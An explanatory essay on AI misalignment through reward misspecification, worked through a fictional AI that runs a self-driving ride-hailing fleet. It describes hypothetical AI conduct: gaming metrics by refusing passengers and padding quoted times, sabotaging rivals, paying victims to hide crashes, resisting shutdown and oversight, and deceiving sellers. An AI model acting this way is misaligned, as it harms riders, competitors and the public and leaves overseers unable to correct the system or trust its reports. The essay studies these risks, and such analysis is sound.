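# Danger without malice: would a capable AI running a self-driving fleet pursue harmful goals?

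## The claim that competence, not malice, is the danger

According to a familiar argument about artificial intelligence, a very capable system could do great harm even if it had no ill will and its builders meant no harm. The harm would come from the system's skill at reaching the objective its developers wrote down, when that objective leaves out something people care about. How convincing this is depends a good deal on the case. Suppose a fictional ride-hailing company gives one AI control of its self-driving cars, dispatch, prices and dealings with the public, from answering complaints to writing to city officials. The company scores the AI on passengers' reviews, safety, delays and market share, all of which a real operator might track. The managers want good service and a profit, the engineers want safe cars, and nobody involved wants harm. Would such an AI, if it were capable enough,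 pursue harmful goals?

### The terms of the argument

A *reward function* is a rule that assigns a numerical score to what a system does. Developers use it to train the system or to choose its actions while it runs. The fleet's reward function combines the four measures into one score, which is higher on days with better reviews, fewer crashes, shorter delays and a larger market share. A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose an action in each situation. The fleet's policy might include raising fares by a fifth and moving idle cars towards the railway station when rain starts at five in the afternoon.

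An *optimiser* is a system or procedure that searches for the actions or policies with the highest score. The program that trains the fleet's AI is certainly an optimiser, because it tries out many dispatch policies in simulation and keeps adjusting them towards whatever scored well. The trained AI may or may not be one. It might compare thousands of possible price lists every night and pick the one with the best predicted score, or it might repeat habits that scored well in the past without comparing any options.

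The company can't measure good service directly, so it uses a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. Star ratings are a proxy for good service, and recorded crashes are a proxy for safety. A proxy can change without any change in what it represents. For example, the AI could raise its ratings by offering riders a discount in exchange for five stars, without improving the service.

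An *instrumental goal* is one that a system pursues because it helps achieve another goal. For an AI running the fleet, adding charging stations would be an instrumental goal, since cars that charge nearby reach passengers sooner. Staying switched on could be another. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) argues that if a system's goal is to play good chess, and it can't play once it is turned off, then it should try to avoid being turned off. The same reasoning applies to a system whose goal is to provide rides.

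The *horizon* is how far into the future a system counts rewards. Designers often set it with a discount factor, a number just below 1 by which they multiply a reward once for each step until it arrives. With a factor of 0.9 a day, a good review a month from now counts for about 4 per cent as much as a good review today. With 0.999 a day, it counts for about 97 per cent as much, so the AI has reason to take into account things, such as next month's licence hearing, that would barely affect its choices at 0.9.

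### Malice, indifference and error

Suppose the fleet stops sending cars to the streets around a hospital. The cause would be malice, meaning a desire to harm others for its own sake, if the AI withdrew the cars because patients would suffer. It would be indifference if trips there run late, late trips lower the AI's score, and nothing in the score counts patients who cannot get home. It would be error if someone had loaded a map that left out the hospital's access road. A patient waiting outside could not tell these causes apart, but the company could by trying different fixes. Adding missed hospital trips to the score would bring the cars back if the AI was indifferent, and correcting the map would bring them back if it was mistaken, but neither change would do much if it was malicious.

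The argument assumes only indifference, which makes it harder to dismiss than the version in films, because no one has to explain how a dispatch program came to hate people. The program only has to rank plans by a score that leaves out some people's interests. Two plans that differ only in how they affect those people get the same score. If the plan that is worse for them has even slightly better passenger ratings or travel times, the program chooses it.

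An AI that is indifferent to people can still harm them deliberately. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an essay on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect advanced AI to be "indifferent to humanity" and to cause harm either as a side effect or as a stepping stone. The stranded patients are a side effect. If the AI spread false stories about a rival's crash record, the damage to the rival would be a stepping stone, because the plan would work only if the rival suffered, but that suffering would be useful to the system only for the market share it brought.

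Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), where AGI means artificial general intelligence, divides the sources of harm into misuse, misalignment (roughly, a system that works against its developers' intentions), mistakes and structural risks. It treats mistakes as a much less worrying source of severe harm than misuse or misalignment because, with no adversary involved, standard safety engineering such as testing should work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones. An error in a fleet's map, for example, stays in the same place until an inspector finds it. Testing is less reassuring when a system searches for high-scoring plans, because the search tends to settle on the harmful plans that the tests failed to penalise.

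How much of AI failure has a consistent direction at all is an empirical matter, and Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure it. They count as error any departure from the desired result and split it into bias, a consistent lean towards one wrong outcome, and variance, the scatter between attempts at the same task:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

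Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose one dispatcher brings every car six minutes late. Its bias is 6, its squared error is 36 and its incoherence is 0. Another dispatcher brings half its cars six minutes early and half six minutes late. Its squared error is also 36, but its bias is 0 and its incoherence is 1. The argument about competence concerns the first dispatcher, whose error comes entirely from bias.

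Hägele and colleagues gave models such as Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini the same science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk, usually at least 30 times each. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that came from inconsistency between attempts. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were more consistent on easy questions but, in a noisy trend, less consistent on the hardest. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures will sometimes resemble industrial accidents and will less often involve a model steadily pursuing a wrong goal.

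That is a real difficulty for the argument because running a fleet is a very long task, but I would not rely on it too heavily.

The models date from 2025. Incoherence is a share of total error, so it can rise while failures of every kind become rarer. A company with thousands of cars can also average over many attempts, which removes scatter but leaves bias in place. Consistent failure doesn't prove that the AI has a wrong goal, since the faulty map would strand the same patients every night.

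### How the claim took shape

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips and which turns first the earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. This happens because "a well-meaning team of programmers" makes a big mistake in designing its goal system.

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, uses a simpler machine, a chess-playing robot, to challenge the assumption that AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture he gave in March 2008, Omohundro (2009) says that unless its designers took great care, the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. These behaviors all follow from the goal of playing chess, because the robot can't play once it is turned off,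 and space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal. The goal gives the robot no reason to avoid hurting anyone while getting them.

Omohundro also compared the robot to a human sociopath obsessed with chess, which invites the misreading that the argument is meant to prevent. His word "drive" can mislead in the same way. He meant a tendency that will be present unless explicitly counteracted, but Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, objected that the word suggests a felt urge. Most people file a tax return because not filing one would interfere with other things they want, and nobody says they have a drive to do it.

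Bostrom also defined the relevant competence, which he called intelligence, as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. His orthogonality thesis holds that a system's intelligence places almost no limit on its final goals, so a brilliant planner and a poor one could, in principle, want nearly anything. (A companion thesis, instrumental convergence, holds that many different final goals give reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones.) If the orthogonality thesis is right, the company cannot assume that an AI that plans better will also be kinder. But the thesis covers only which combinations are possible, not which ones a given training method will produce.

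The slogan comes from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who took questions on Reddit in 2015. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces his answers. A teacher who had what he called "The Terminator Conversation" with his students wrote that software has no motives and merely optimises a function that people wrote, and that the real danger is the unpredictability of complex code in unusual cases. Hawking agreed that the media misrepresent the worry, then replied: "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." He said a superintelligent AI would be extremely good at accomplishing its goals, and people would be in trouble if those goals were not aligned with theirs. He compared this to someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who probably doesn't hate ants but would still flood an anthill in the project's area.

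The teacher and Hawking were closer to each other than to the films, but they disagreed about the source of the danger, which affects whether better code would make the fleet safer. The teacher feared error, which should shrink as the code improves, while Hawking feared a system that works very well, a danger that better code makes worse. Hawking's anthill analogy also assumes that the ants have no planning law, no regulator and no way to switch off the dam. The people around a self-driving fleet have all three, at least at the start.

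The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, gives the example closest to the fleet in its introduction *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. A passenger asks an obedient intelligent car to get to the airport as fast as possible, and arrives "chased by helicopters and covered in vomit". The car did what the passenger literally asked, because its objective included only speed, not comfort or traffic laws. The helicopters carry the overseers, who in this case arrive too late to change the plan.

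### What it means for a system to have an aim

All of these examples describe what a machine is trying to do, and a sceptic may fairly ask whether that assumes the machine has a mind. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky uses the word "aim" in a sense that assumes much less. His example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue calculates what results each possible move might have and how the move might fit into a longer plan. The more likely a plan is to end in checkmate for its side, the more likely Deep Blue is to make the moves in that plan. Karnofsky can therefore describe Deep Blue as aiming for checkmate without mentioning a desire, a feeling or an experience.

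Karnofsky then applies the same reasoning to an AI assistant that has a web browser, limited authority to pay from its user's bank account, and the request "Please buy me a great TV for a great price." Through the browser, it can send emails, make phone calls, and write and run code. It could also lie to a seller or exploit a security hole. If such actions lead to a better television for less money, a system that chooses actions by their results can choose them without malice. Karnofsky does not claim that this shows the behaviour is likely. He grants that a company would probably notice a deceptive shopping assistant and stop it, but worries that the company would stop only what it could detect.

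He adds that it may be more accurate to describe the assistant as aiming for a high satisfaction score from its user. The goal of the AI running the fleet is ambiguous in the same way. An AI that aims for satisfied passengers and one that aims for five-star reviews behave alike on most days, but differently when a bad ride could still earn a good review.

The Future of Life Institute gives the example of a heat-seeking missile, whose behaviour is easiest to explain as having the goal of hitting a target. The missile endangers the person it is chasing whether or not machines can really have goals. The fleet argument uses "goal" in this behavioural sense throughout, so it matters a great deal whether the dispatch system selects its actions by their results, but not whether the system is conscious.

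### Five premises

For the argument to establish that the fleet's AI would pursue harmful goals, all of the following have to hold:

1. The reward omits something that matters.
2. The best-scoring plans within the system's reach sacrifice what the reward omits.
3. Over a long horizon, resources and continued operation raise the score.
4. Training yields a system that pursues the score or something close to it.
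5. Law, rivals and overseers do not make harmful plans cost more than they gain.

Each of these claims can be false even if the others are true. With only four measures, the company has almost certainly left something out, but it may notice the important omissions and add them. Pursuing the four measures may also achieve what they leave out. For example, driving that avoids crashes is mostly acceptable to pedestrians, even if they never leave reviews.

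The argument depends heavily on the phrase "within the system's reach" in premise 2. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from a research project at Utrecht University, objects to Omohundro that a chess program searches only the space its designers defined, the game of chess. Stealing hardware is not a chess move, so no amount of computing power will lead the program to it. This seems right about chess programs. But Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that takes actions in the world, and the Utrecht post concedes that a chess algorithm whose permitted actions extended beyond the game could be expected to find the tactics he describes. The dispute is therefore about which actions the system can take. A fleet AI that only assigns cars to passengers has few ways to hurt a rival. The fictional company also let its AI set prices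 and write to officials, which put many more plans within its reach.

Premise 3 depends on how far ahead the AI counts rewards. If it counts only those from the current shift, it places no value on a charging station that opens next year or on being switched on tomorrow.

The literature is divided on premise 4. *The HAL dilemma* (2025), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, restates the claim for policymakers as a danger of obedience and asserts that all current AI systems are optimisation engines. Hägele and colleagues disagree about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They say these models are not optimisers before reinforcement learning (training by reward), and that developers have to train them to act as optimisers. If that training only partly succeeds, the AI running the fleet could have no steady aim, or an aim that nobody wrote down.

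Premise 5 concerns the influence of the people affected. Bostrom accepted that designers might set things up so that an agent best achieves its own goal by promoting human welfare, but he warned that its behavior would change as soon as this stopped being true. A further problem for the fleet is that a fine paid from the company's bank account does not change the star ratings, crashes, delays or market share that make up the AI's score. The fine deters the managers, but it affects the AI only if they respond by rewriting the score, restricting the system or taking cars off the road.

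The conclusion needs all five premises, so moderate doubt about each makes it much less likely that the whole argument holds. Someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole argument about 33 per cent. Those figures are only an illustration, and some harms don't require all five premises. The harm in the example of the car on the way to the airport doesn't require a long horizon, and a fleet with a faulty map can strand patients even if all five premises are false.

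## Writing the fleet's reward function and finding what it omits

The claim that a reward leaves out something important is easiest to test on a reward that someone has written down. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020), in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, imagine a developer whose self-driving car is safe enough to release but not an expert driver. The developer puts millions of these cars on the road and lets reinforcement learning go on improving how they drive. The reward is a weighted sum of safety, usefulness and comfort:

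$$R = c_s R_s + c_u R_u + c_c R_c$$

The safety term $R_s$ is −1 if an accident occurs and 0 otherwise. The usefulness term $R_u$ is a penalty for driving below the speed limit, averaged over time. A car doing 30 km/h where the limit is 50 gets −20, and a car doing 50 gets 0. The comfort term $R_c$ penalizes jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a lurch. The three $c$'s are weights, and the example assumes the designers have balanced them well.

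Then one day all the cars stop. The confused passengers get out, and the empty cars lock their doors and drive along the highway at exactly the speed limit.

This plan scores best because all three terms are penalties, so none can rise above 0, and an empty car holding a steady speed on a highway gets close to 0 on each. Carrying a passenger always lowers the score. The car has to pull in, stop at the kerb and pull out, then do the same at the destination. Stopping and starting both produce jerk, and while the car is stopped, its shortfall from the speed limit is the entire limit. City streets add traffic lights and more chances of an accident. Stopping once to let the passengers out lowers the score slightly, but the usefulness and comfort terms are averages, so that stop matters less the longer the car then drives.

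Better weights would not help, because the empty car comes close to the maximum on all three terms. The reward function is missing a term for carrying people. A smaller gap is that the usefulness term penalises only speeds below the limit, so a car doing 70 in a 50 zone also gets 0, and only the risk of an accident counts against speeding.

Nobody has seen real cars do this, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say it would be no catastrophe, since any human observer would notice. *DriveMind* (2025) found a simpler failure in experiments comparing several driving rewards. When the reward contained only penalties, with nothing for making progress, the best strategy was often to stay parked. A penalty for slowness fixes this, but in the thought experiment the same penalty makes empty driving attractive. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assert, without proving it, that however many obvious terms designers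 add, a strong enough optimiser will find a solution they did not expect.

Researchers have added terms to the reward. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trains simulated cars on a reward that sums nine terms, with coefficients ranging from 3 for a collision to 0.000025 for each time step. The main objective in *STEER* (2026) combines safety, staying on the drivable road and progress along the route. Both measure driving, but a ride-hailing company also has to measure how well its business is doing.

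### Four measures and what they stand for

The fictional company uses this formula, which, like all the fleet's figures below, is an invention for illustration:

$$R = 10(S - 4) - 5C - D + 20M$$

$S$ is the mean star rating, $C$ the number of recorded crashes per million km, $D$ the mean delay in minutes and $M$ the market share, from 0 to 1. In an ordinary month the fleet has 4.8 stars, one crash per million km, a mean delay of four minutes and 30 per cent of the market. Its score is 8 − 5 − 4 + 6 = 5. The company included market share to address the problem of the emptied cars, because a fleet that carries nobody has no share and loses those 6 points.

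**Star ratings** stand in for good service. Fortune (2018) reported on a study of an online freelance marketplace, which found that ratings inflate easily when customers are rating a person. Many customers who were unhappy in private still gave five stars in public. Ratings of a driverless car may inflate less, since people readily leave bad reviews for things. Ratings do carry information. *Service Quality on Online Platforms* (Athey and Castillo) used telemetry as an objective measure of driving quality and found that Uber drivers drove better after warnings about their low ratings. But passengers can only rate what they notice, so someone dozing in the back may give five stars to a car that has just forced a cyclist onto the pavement.

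Instead of stars, the reward could use whether passengers come back. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023), a review of the rewards used in self-driving research, suggests that this may be more useful than passengers' survey answers. This measure also has a gap, since people come back to a bad service when there is no other.

**Recorded crashes** are the reward function's measure of harm. A dented bumper and a dead pedestrian each count as one crash, so a month with one death scores better than a month with two dents. The count also omits unreported collisions and crashes that the fleet causes between other vehicles. Knox and colleagues make a similar complaint about the official figures in California, where companies must report how far their cars drive between disengagements (when the automation switches off or a safety driver takes over). A cautious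 safety driver who often takes over prevents collisions but makes that figure worse.

Dividing crashes by distance leaves another gap, because the fleet can raise its score by driving more without preventing any crashes. Suppose it has 10 crashes in 10 million km, then sends empty cars around a quiet highway for another 10 million km and has one more crash. $C$ still falls from 1 to 0.55, which raises the score by 2.25 points.

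If the company measures **delay** against the arrival time quoted to the passenger, the AI can reduce it by quoting 25 minutes for a 15-minute trip. The time the passenger needed to arrive would be a better standard, but the company rarely knows it. Knox and colleagues give the example of a passenger going to a drug store, who may want a snack or may urgently need medicine. A mean also hides bad cases. If 99 passengers arrive on time and one arrives 100 minutes late, the mean delay is one minute. Requests the fleet refuses don't count as delays.

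**Market share** is meant to reflect how much people prefer the service, and a better service should raise it. Fares below cost, or a contract that keeps other companies out of the airport's pick-up area, would also raise it, even if passengers liked the rides no better.

### The exchange rates in the formula

Adding the four measures together also lets a gain in one offset a loss in another. One extra crash per million km lowers the score by 5 points. Cutting the mean delay by five minutes, gaining half a star, or gaining 25 percentage points of market share would each make up for that loss. For a fleet that drives 100 million km a year, one extra crash per million km is 100 extra crashes a year. A plan that caused those crashes but increased market share by 26 percentage points would still raise the score.

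Passengers might accept the rate at which the formula trades crashes against delay, or something like it, because people who drive to work already accept some danger to save time. The passengers who save the time also bear part of the risk. When the formula trades crashes against market share, the company gets the benefit, but the crashes happen to its passengers and to anyone else on the road. A head of safety who approves the formula also approves that rate, though it is hard to imagine her approving it on its own.

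One response is to forbid such trades. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes how developers could verify that once a car is in an unsafe situation, none of its rewards can rise, so that comfort or progress cannot make up for a loss of safety. This works for a car that is too close to an obstacle, but it is harder to apply to a whole fleet, because the only way to avoid all risk is to keep every car parked.

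The US Department of Transportation weighs small risks of death against costs using the value of a statistical life, which was 11.6 million dollars in 2020, according to Knox and colleagues. The fleet's formula also implies a price for crashes. If trips average 10 km, a million km is 100,000 trips, and five minutes of waiting on each comes to about 8,300 hours. At 20 dollars an hour, the formula equates one crash with about 167,000 dollars' worth of waiting. That is a high price for a dented bumper, but only about a seventieth of the government's figure for a life. Changing the weight on $C$ cannot correct both, because $C$ counts a dented bumper and a fatal crash the same way.

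### Eight checks on published driving rewards

Knox and colleagues studied how other designers had written reward functions for driving. They gathered 19 papers that trained driving systems by reinforcement learning. Thirteen were all they could find at leading robotics and machine-learning venues, and six came from respected venues more focused on driving. They picked ten arbitrarily for close study, wrote to the researchers for details the papers had left out, and then applied eight checks.

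| Problem | What it means | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | The reward includes hints about how to drive, such as staying in the middle of the lane, as well as results | 13 of 19 contained such hints, and 2 more arguably did |
| Wrong preferences | An outcome that people agree is worse gets a higher score | 7 of 9 |
| Wrong tolerance of risk | The reward favours driving at a crash rate that people would not accept | 9 of 9 |
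| Loopholes | Trained cars learn bad behaviour that the reward encourages | No blatant case, one mild one |
| Missing attributes | A result that matters is not in the reward | 10 of 10 |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same result | Not counted |
| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjust the reward until the trained car looks right | 8 of the 8 who described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out part of the reward or the task | 9 of 10 |

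Failing any of the first five tests indicates a flaw in the reward, while failing any of the last three is a warning. Knox and colleagues call their test for missing attributes highly subjective, because nobody has settled which attributes a driving reward needs.

The preprint *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) compares two outcomes that almost anyone could rank. In one, a car stays parked, and in the other, it drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Knox and colleagues could calculate totals for nine reward functions, and seven gave the crash a higher total. The calculations are in an appendix. The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 2 points for leaving the lane entirely and 0.00002 for total collision damage. On a 1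 km route, a car that drives 500 metres, reaches 60 km/h, leaves its lane and crashes gets 500 + 3 − 2 − 0.00002, or about 501, while the parked car gets 0.

The two remaining rewards did rank the parked car above the certain crash, so Knox and colleagues looked at how often a car could crash before parking scored better than driving. Let $p$ be the share of trips that succeed, and $G$ the total reward for a trip. Driving and parking come out level when

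$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

One of these rewards, for crossing an intersection, gives +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. A successful crossing scores 0.8, a crash halfway scores −10.1, and waiting until time runs out scores −1. Driving and waiting score equally when the probability $p$ of a safe crossing is about 0.83, or roughly five successful crossings for each crash. Since a crossing is about 20 metres long, driving scores higher than waiting as long as the car gets more than 110 metres between collisions.

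The strictest of the nine rewards required 1.02 km between collisions. Knox and colleagues estimate that a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 drives about 2,000 times as far between collisions.

These crash penalties are lenient because a beginner crashes constantly, and a heavy penalty may teach it not to move, as happened with the parked cars in *DriveMind*. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the car improves. The reward functions were written for research, mostly for simulated cars and in one case for a racing game, so the results do not describe what companies use on public roads.

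The trained cars also did not exploit their rewards in any blatant way. In the table's mild example, a racing car stuck to the middle of the track, as its reward encouraged, and so missed the fastest line. Knox and colleagues think trial and error may explain why there was nothing worse, because researchers would have noticed a disastrous loophole and changed the reward. This should only partly reassure the fleet's managers, because trial and error removes only the loopholes that a particular learning system finds during testing, and designers often train the final system for longer than the ones they tested.

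Later work has done more to change the form of these rewards than to settle how to check them. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) replaces the long sum with one main term, the share of the route completed. Breaking a rule either ends the attempt or multiplies the reward by a number below 1, so a car that breaks more rules keeps less of its reward. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards apart from the eight checks, some of which it describes as impractical to apply by hand to a task as complex as driving. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still calls reward design an open problem.

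### Three of the checks applied to the fleet

The fleet's formula is short enough to check by hand. We can check which outcomes it favours by comparing the ordinary month, which scores 5, with a month in which the fleet gives a single flawless ride. The passenger leaves five stars, there is no crash or delay, and market share is practically zero. That month scores 10, though no manager would choose it. Stars, crashes and delay are averages or rates, so only market share, which the company added to prevent empty cars, reflects how many people the fleet carries. With the ordinary month's stars, crashes and delay, the fleet would need more than 55 per cent of the market to outscore the single ride.

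The company does better on the risk check. A parked fleet has no rides to average, so the managers have to choose its score. If they choose 0, running the fleet beats parking it as long as there are fewer than two crashes per million km, or one per 500,000 km, because an ordinary month's stars, delay and market share add up to 10 points. The figures from Knox and colleagues imply that a sober driver of 16 or 17 has a police-reported collision about every 75,000 km. If the managers let the parked fleet keep its 4.8 stars, parking scores 8 and the limit tightens to one crash per 2.5 million km. Either way, the formula is far stricter than any of the nine published rewards. But the AI will mostly choose between different ways of running the fleet, where the exchange rates apply, and will rarely have to choose whether to park it.

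The measures also overlap, which changes those rates. A late car annoys its passenger, who leaves fewer stars and may use another company next time. If each extra minute of mean delay also lowers the rating by 0.05 stars and market share by one percentage point, it reduces the reward by 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.7 points instead of 1. An extra crash per million km still reduces it by 5 if few customers hear about it. So the AI could make up for that crash by cutting mean delay by about three minutes, not the five that the managers thought they had agreed to.

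### What no term mentions

Knox and colleagues list eight things a driving reward should cover: progress to the destination, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience, and effects outside the vehicle. The fleet's formula includes collisions, time and the passenger's experience, at least by proxy, and touches on progress through market share. It has no term for obeying the law, so if speeding cut the mean delay by a minute and caused no recorded crash, the score would rise by a point. *Toward a Rational and Ethical Sociotechnical System of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) uses a longer list, asking experts to judge the importance of 21 effects of self-driving cars, 13 harms and eight benefits.

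The formula counts people who are not customers only if a car hits them. The score doesn't change if an elderly man stops crossing his street because the cars frighten him, or if a dozen cars wait outside someone's bedroom window every night. Some of these people would be customers if they could. Someone without a smartphone can't book a ride, so she never appears in the delay figures, however long she waits for a bus.

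The reward also omits workers, both the people who clean and repair the cars and the taxi drivers the fleet replaces. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a case in which self-driving cars work as designed, but professional drivers lose their jobs and social unrest follows. They say this is clearly not an AI issue, since any technology can have such effects. That may be a sensible limit for a theory of AI failure, but it does not help a company decide what to put in its reward. An AI that chooses between expanding in one month and expanding over three years, with time for drivers to find other work, gets no points for the slower plan.

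The formula goes beyond omitting harm to competitors and directly rewards it. Suppose people in the city take 100 rides an hour, 30 with the fleet and 70 with its competitors. If the competitors' rides fall to 45 and the fleet still provides 30, its market share rises from 30 to 40 per cent. The score goes up by 2 points, as much as if the AI had cut two minutes from the mean delay, although the fleet carries no more people than before and 25 people an hour have lost their ride.

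The best route for each traveller may not be best for everyone. *Socially-Aware Evaluation Framework for Transportation* (2021) compares routing that minimises each driver's travel time with routing that minimises travel time, or fuel use, across the system, and judges them by separate measures of how the city is doing. The fleet's delay term covers only its own passengers, so a shortcut past a school that saves them a minute improves the score even if it holds up every parent and bus on the street.

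The company could add a term for each of these, but it would have to know what to add. Gilbert (2021) argues in *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics* that a fleet changes the systems around it, and that its operators would have to monitor proxies for those effects before anyone could call its performance robustly good. He also doubts that designers can list all the effects beforehand. Nobody had a concept of jaywalking until cars changed what streets were for, and self-driving cars will probably create activities that no one has thought to measure.

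Some omissions are harmless. If the reward function includes passenger comfort but omits fuel use and tyre wear, the AI still has a reason to drive smoothly, which reduces both. An omission is dangerous when the AI can raise its score by making the omitted thing worse.

One omission may be the company's own ability to correct the system. No term reflects whether managers can inspect the AI, switch it off or change its formula. Suppose engineers want to take every car off the road for two days to repair a brake fault. If the fleet carries no one on two days out of 30, its market share for the month falls from 30 to 28 per cent, which lowers the score by 0.4 points. The repair makes up for that loss only if it later prevents enough recorded crashes or improves the other measures enough. If the engineers want the two days only to find out what the AI has been doing, no term in the formula offsets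 the loss.

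## Finding the plans that score highest

Gaps in a reward function matter only if some plan exploits them, so the table compares the scores of four plans for running the fictional fleet for a month. As before, the figures are invented. The current service has lower ratings than the ordinary month in the earlier examples, but half as many crashes.

| Plan | Stars (S) | Recorded crashes per million km (C) | Mean delay, minutes (D) | Market share (M) | Score (R) | Order of preference for riders and the city |
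|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current service | 4.6 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.30 | 5.5 | 2 |
| A: better driving and routing | 4.7 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.34 | 8.8 | 1 |
| B: refusing trips likely to run late or rate badly, and padding quoted times | 4.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 12.9 | 3 |
| C: obstructing rivals and keeping crashes out of the record | 4.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 26.0 | 4 |

Plan A is what the managers hoped for. The cars brake earlier for cyclists and wait closer to where people will need them, and all four measures improve because the service has improved.

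Under plan B, the AI keeps the better driving but refuses some passengers. Suppose that under plan A one trip in ten arrives 21 minutes late and the rest arrive one minute late, for a mean of three minutes. If the AI can predict the very late trips and refuse them, the mean falls to one minute. Adding half a minute to every quoted time lowers the mean to 0.5 minutes. Nobody gets anywhere sooner, and a tenth of the passengers lose their ride. The AI can raise its ratings similarly, by refusing people who seldom give five stars.

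Under plan C, the AI also books rides with its rivals, cancels them at the last minute, and objects to every permit the rivals apply for. The fleet carries no more people than under plan B, but its share reaches 90 per cent because its rivals lose about 95 per cent of their rides. The AI also offers people in minor collisions cash not to report them, so three crashes in four never enter the record, though the cars crash as often as under plan B.

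These four plans form six pairs. The formula ranks only one pair in the same order as riders and the city do, placing plan A above the current service.

### More ability, same goal

Suppose the company's first AI can change only routes, speeds and waiting places, and tests each change in a traffic simulator. The best plan it can find is plan A. The managers see better ratings and fewer crashes, and reasonably conclude that the system behaves well. The second version also predicts each passenger's delay and rating, so it finds plan B. The third predicts how rivals, crash victims and officials will react, and finds plan C.

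All three versions use the same formula. Version $k$ chooses

$$p_k = \arg\max_{p \in P_k} R(p), \qquad P_1 \subset P_2 \subset P_3$$

where $P_k$ is the set of plans that version $k$ can find and carry out, and "arg max" means the plan in that set with the highest score. Adding plans to a set can never lower the highest score in it, but it can make the chosen plan worse for everyone outside the formula. A year of good behaviour from the first version is therefore weak evidence about the third.

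A more capable AI should also find better honest plans, which the table leaves out. A perfect service, with five stars, no crashes and no delays, would score 10 + 20M. With only 15 per cent of the market, it would beat plan B, so a very capable AI might have no use for that plan. It would need more than 80 per cent to beat plan C, and an AI that could provide a perfect service could also obstruct its rivals.

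Plan C gets its score only if it works. If the city found out and stopped the fleet for the month, the score would be 0. Plan C would still have a higher expected score than plan B if the chance of discovery was below 50 per cent, and a higher one than plan A if it was below 66 per cent. A longer suspension would make plan C less attractive to an AI that also counts later months.

### Goodhart's law

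The table shows an example of Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that can produce this result.

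In *regressional* Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus some noise, so choosing the highest measurement also selects for luck. Suppose the company tries 1,000 dispatch policies for a week each and keeps the one with the best ratings. If luck varies as much as quality does, about half of the winner's lead over the average comes from luck. The winner will probably do worse than the managers expect from its ratings, but it is still likely to be better than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as apparently the easiest variant to beat, because someone who knows how noisy a measure is can allow for the noise.

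*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a measure outside the range in which people saw it track the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than its designers allowed for. In the fleet's records, market share might always have stayed between 25 and 35 per cent and risen whenever the service improved. At 90 per cent, passengers have almost no other company to choose, so a high share no longer shows that they like the service. According to *Embedded Agency*, this variant is harder to anticipate than the regressional one because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up.

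In *causal* Goodhart, an intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. A teacher can raise grades by altering the register, without teaching anyone anything. Padding quoted times and hiding crashes work the same way. The intervention can also be innocent, as when a developer uses a map of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, then builds so many that they slow the wind.

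In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone with different goals exploits the measure. According to a story that may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward. The fleet's managers are in the same position if they reward a clean crash record on the assumption that only careful driving can produce one. This variant requires the most ability. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the language models in its experiments as too weak for adversarial strategies, but calls it entirely plausible that later systems will be capable of them.

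### Why the true reward rises before it falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) offers a geometric explanation of why pursuing a proxy so often helps at first, as it did with plan A. The paper describes each policy by how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. Every policy then corresponds to a point, and together the points fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function corresponds to a direction through the solid, and a policy scores higher the further it lies in that direction. The angle between two reward functions measures how much they disagree. At an angle of zero, they rank all policies identically.

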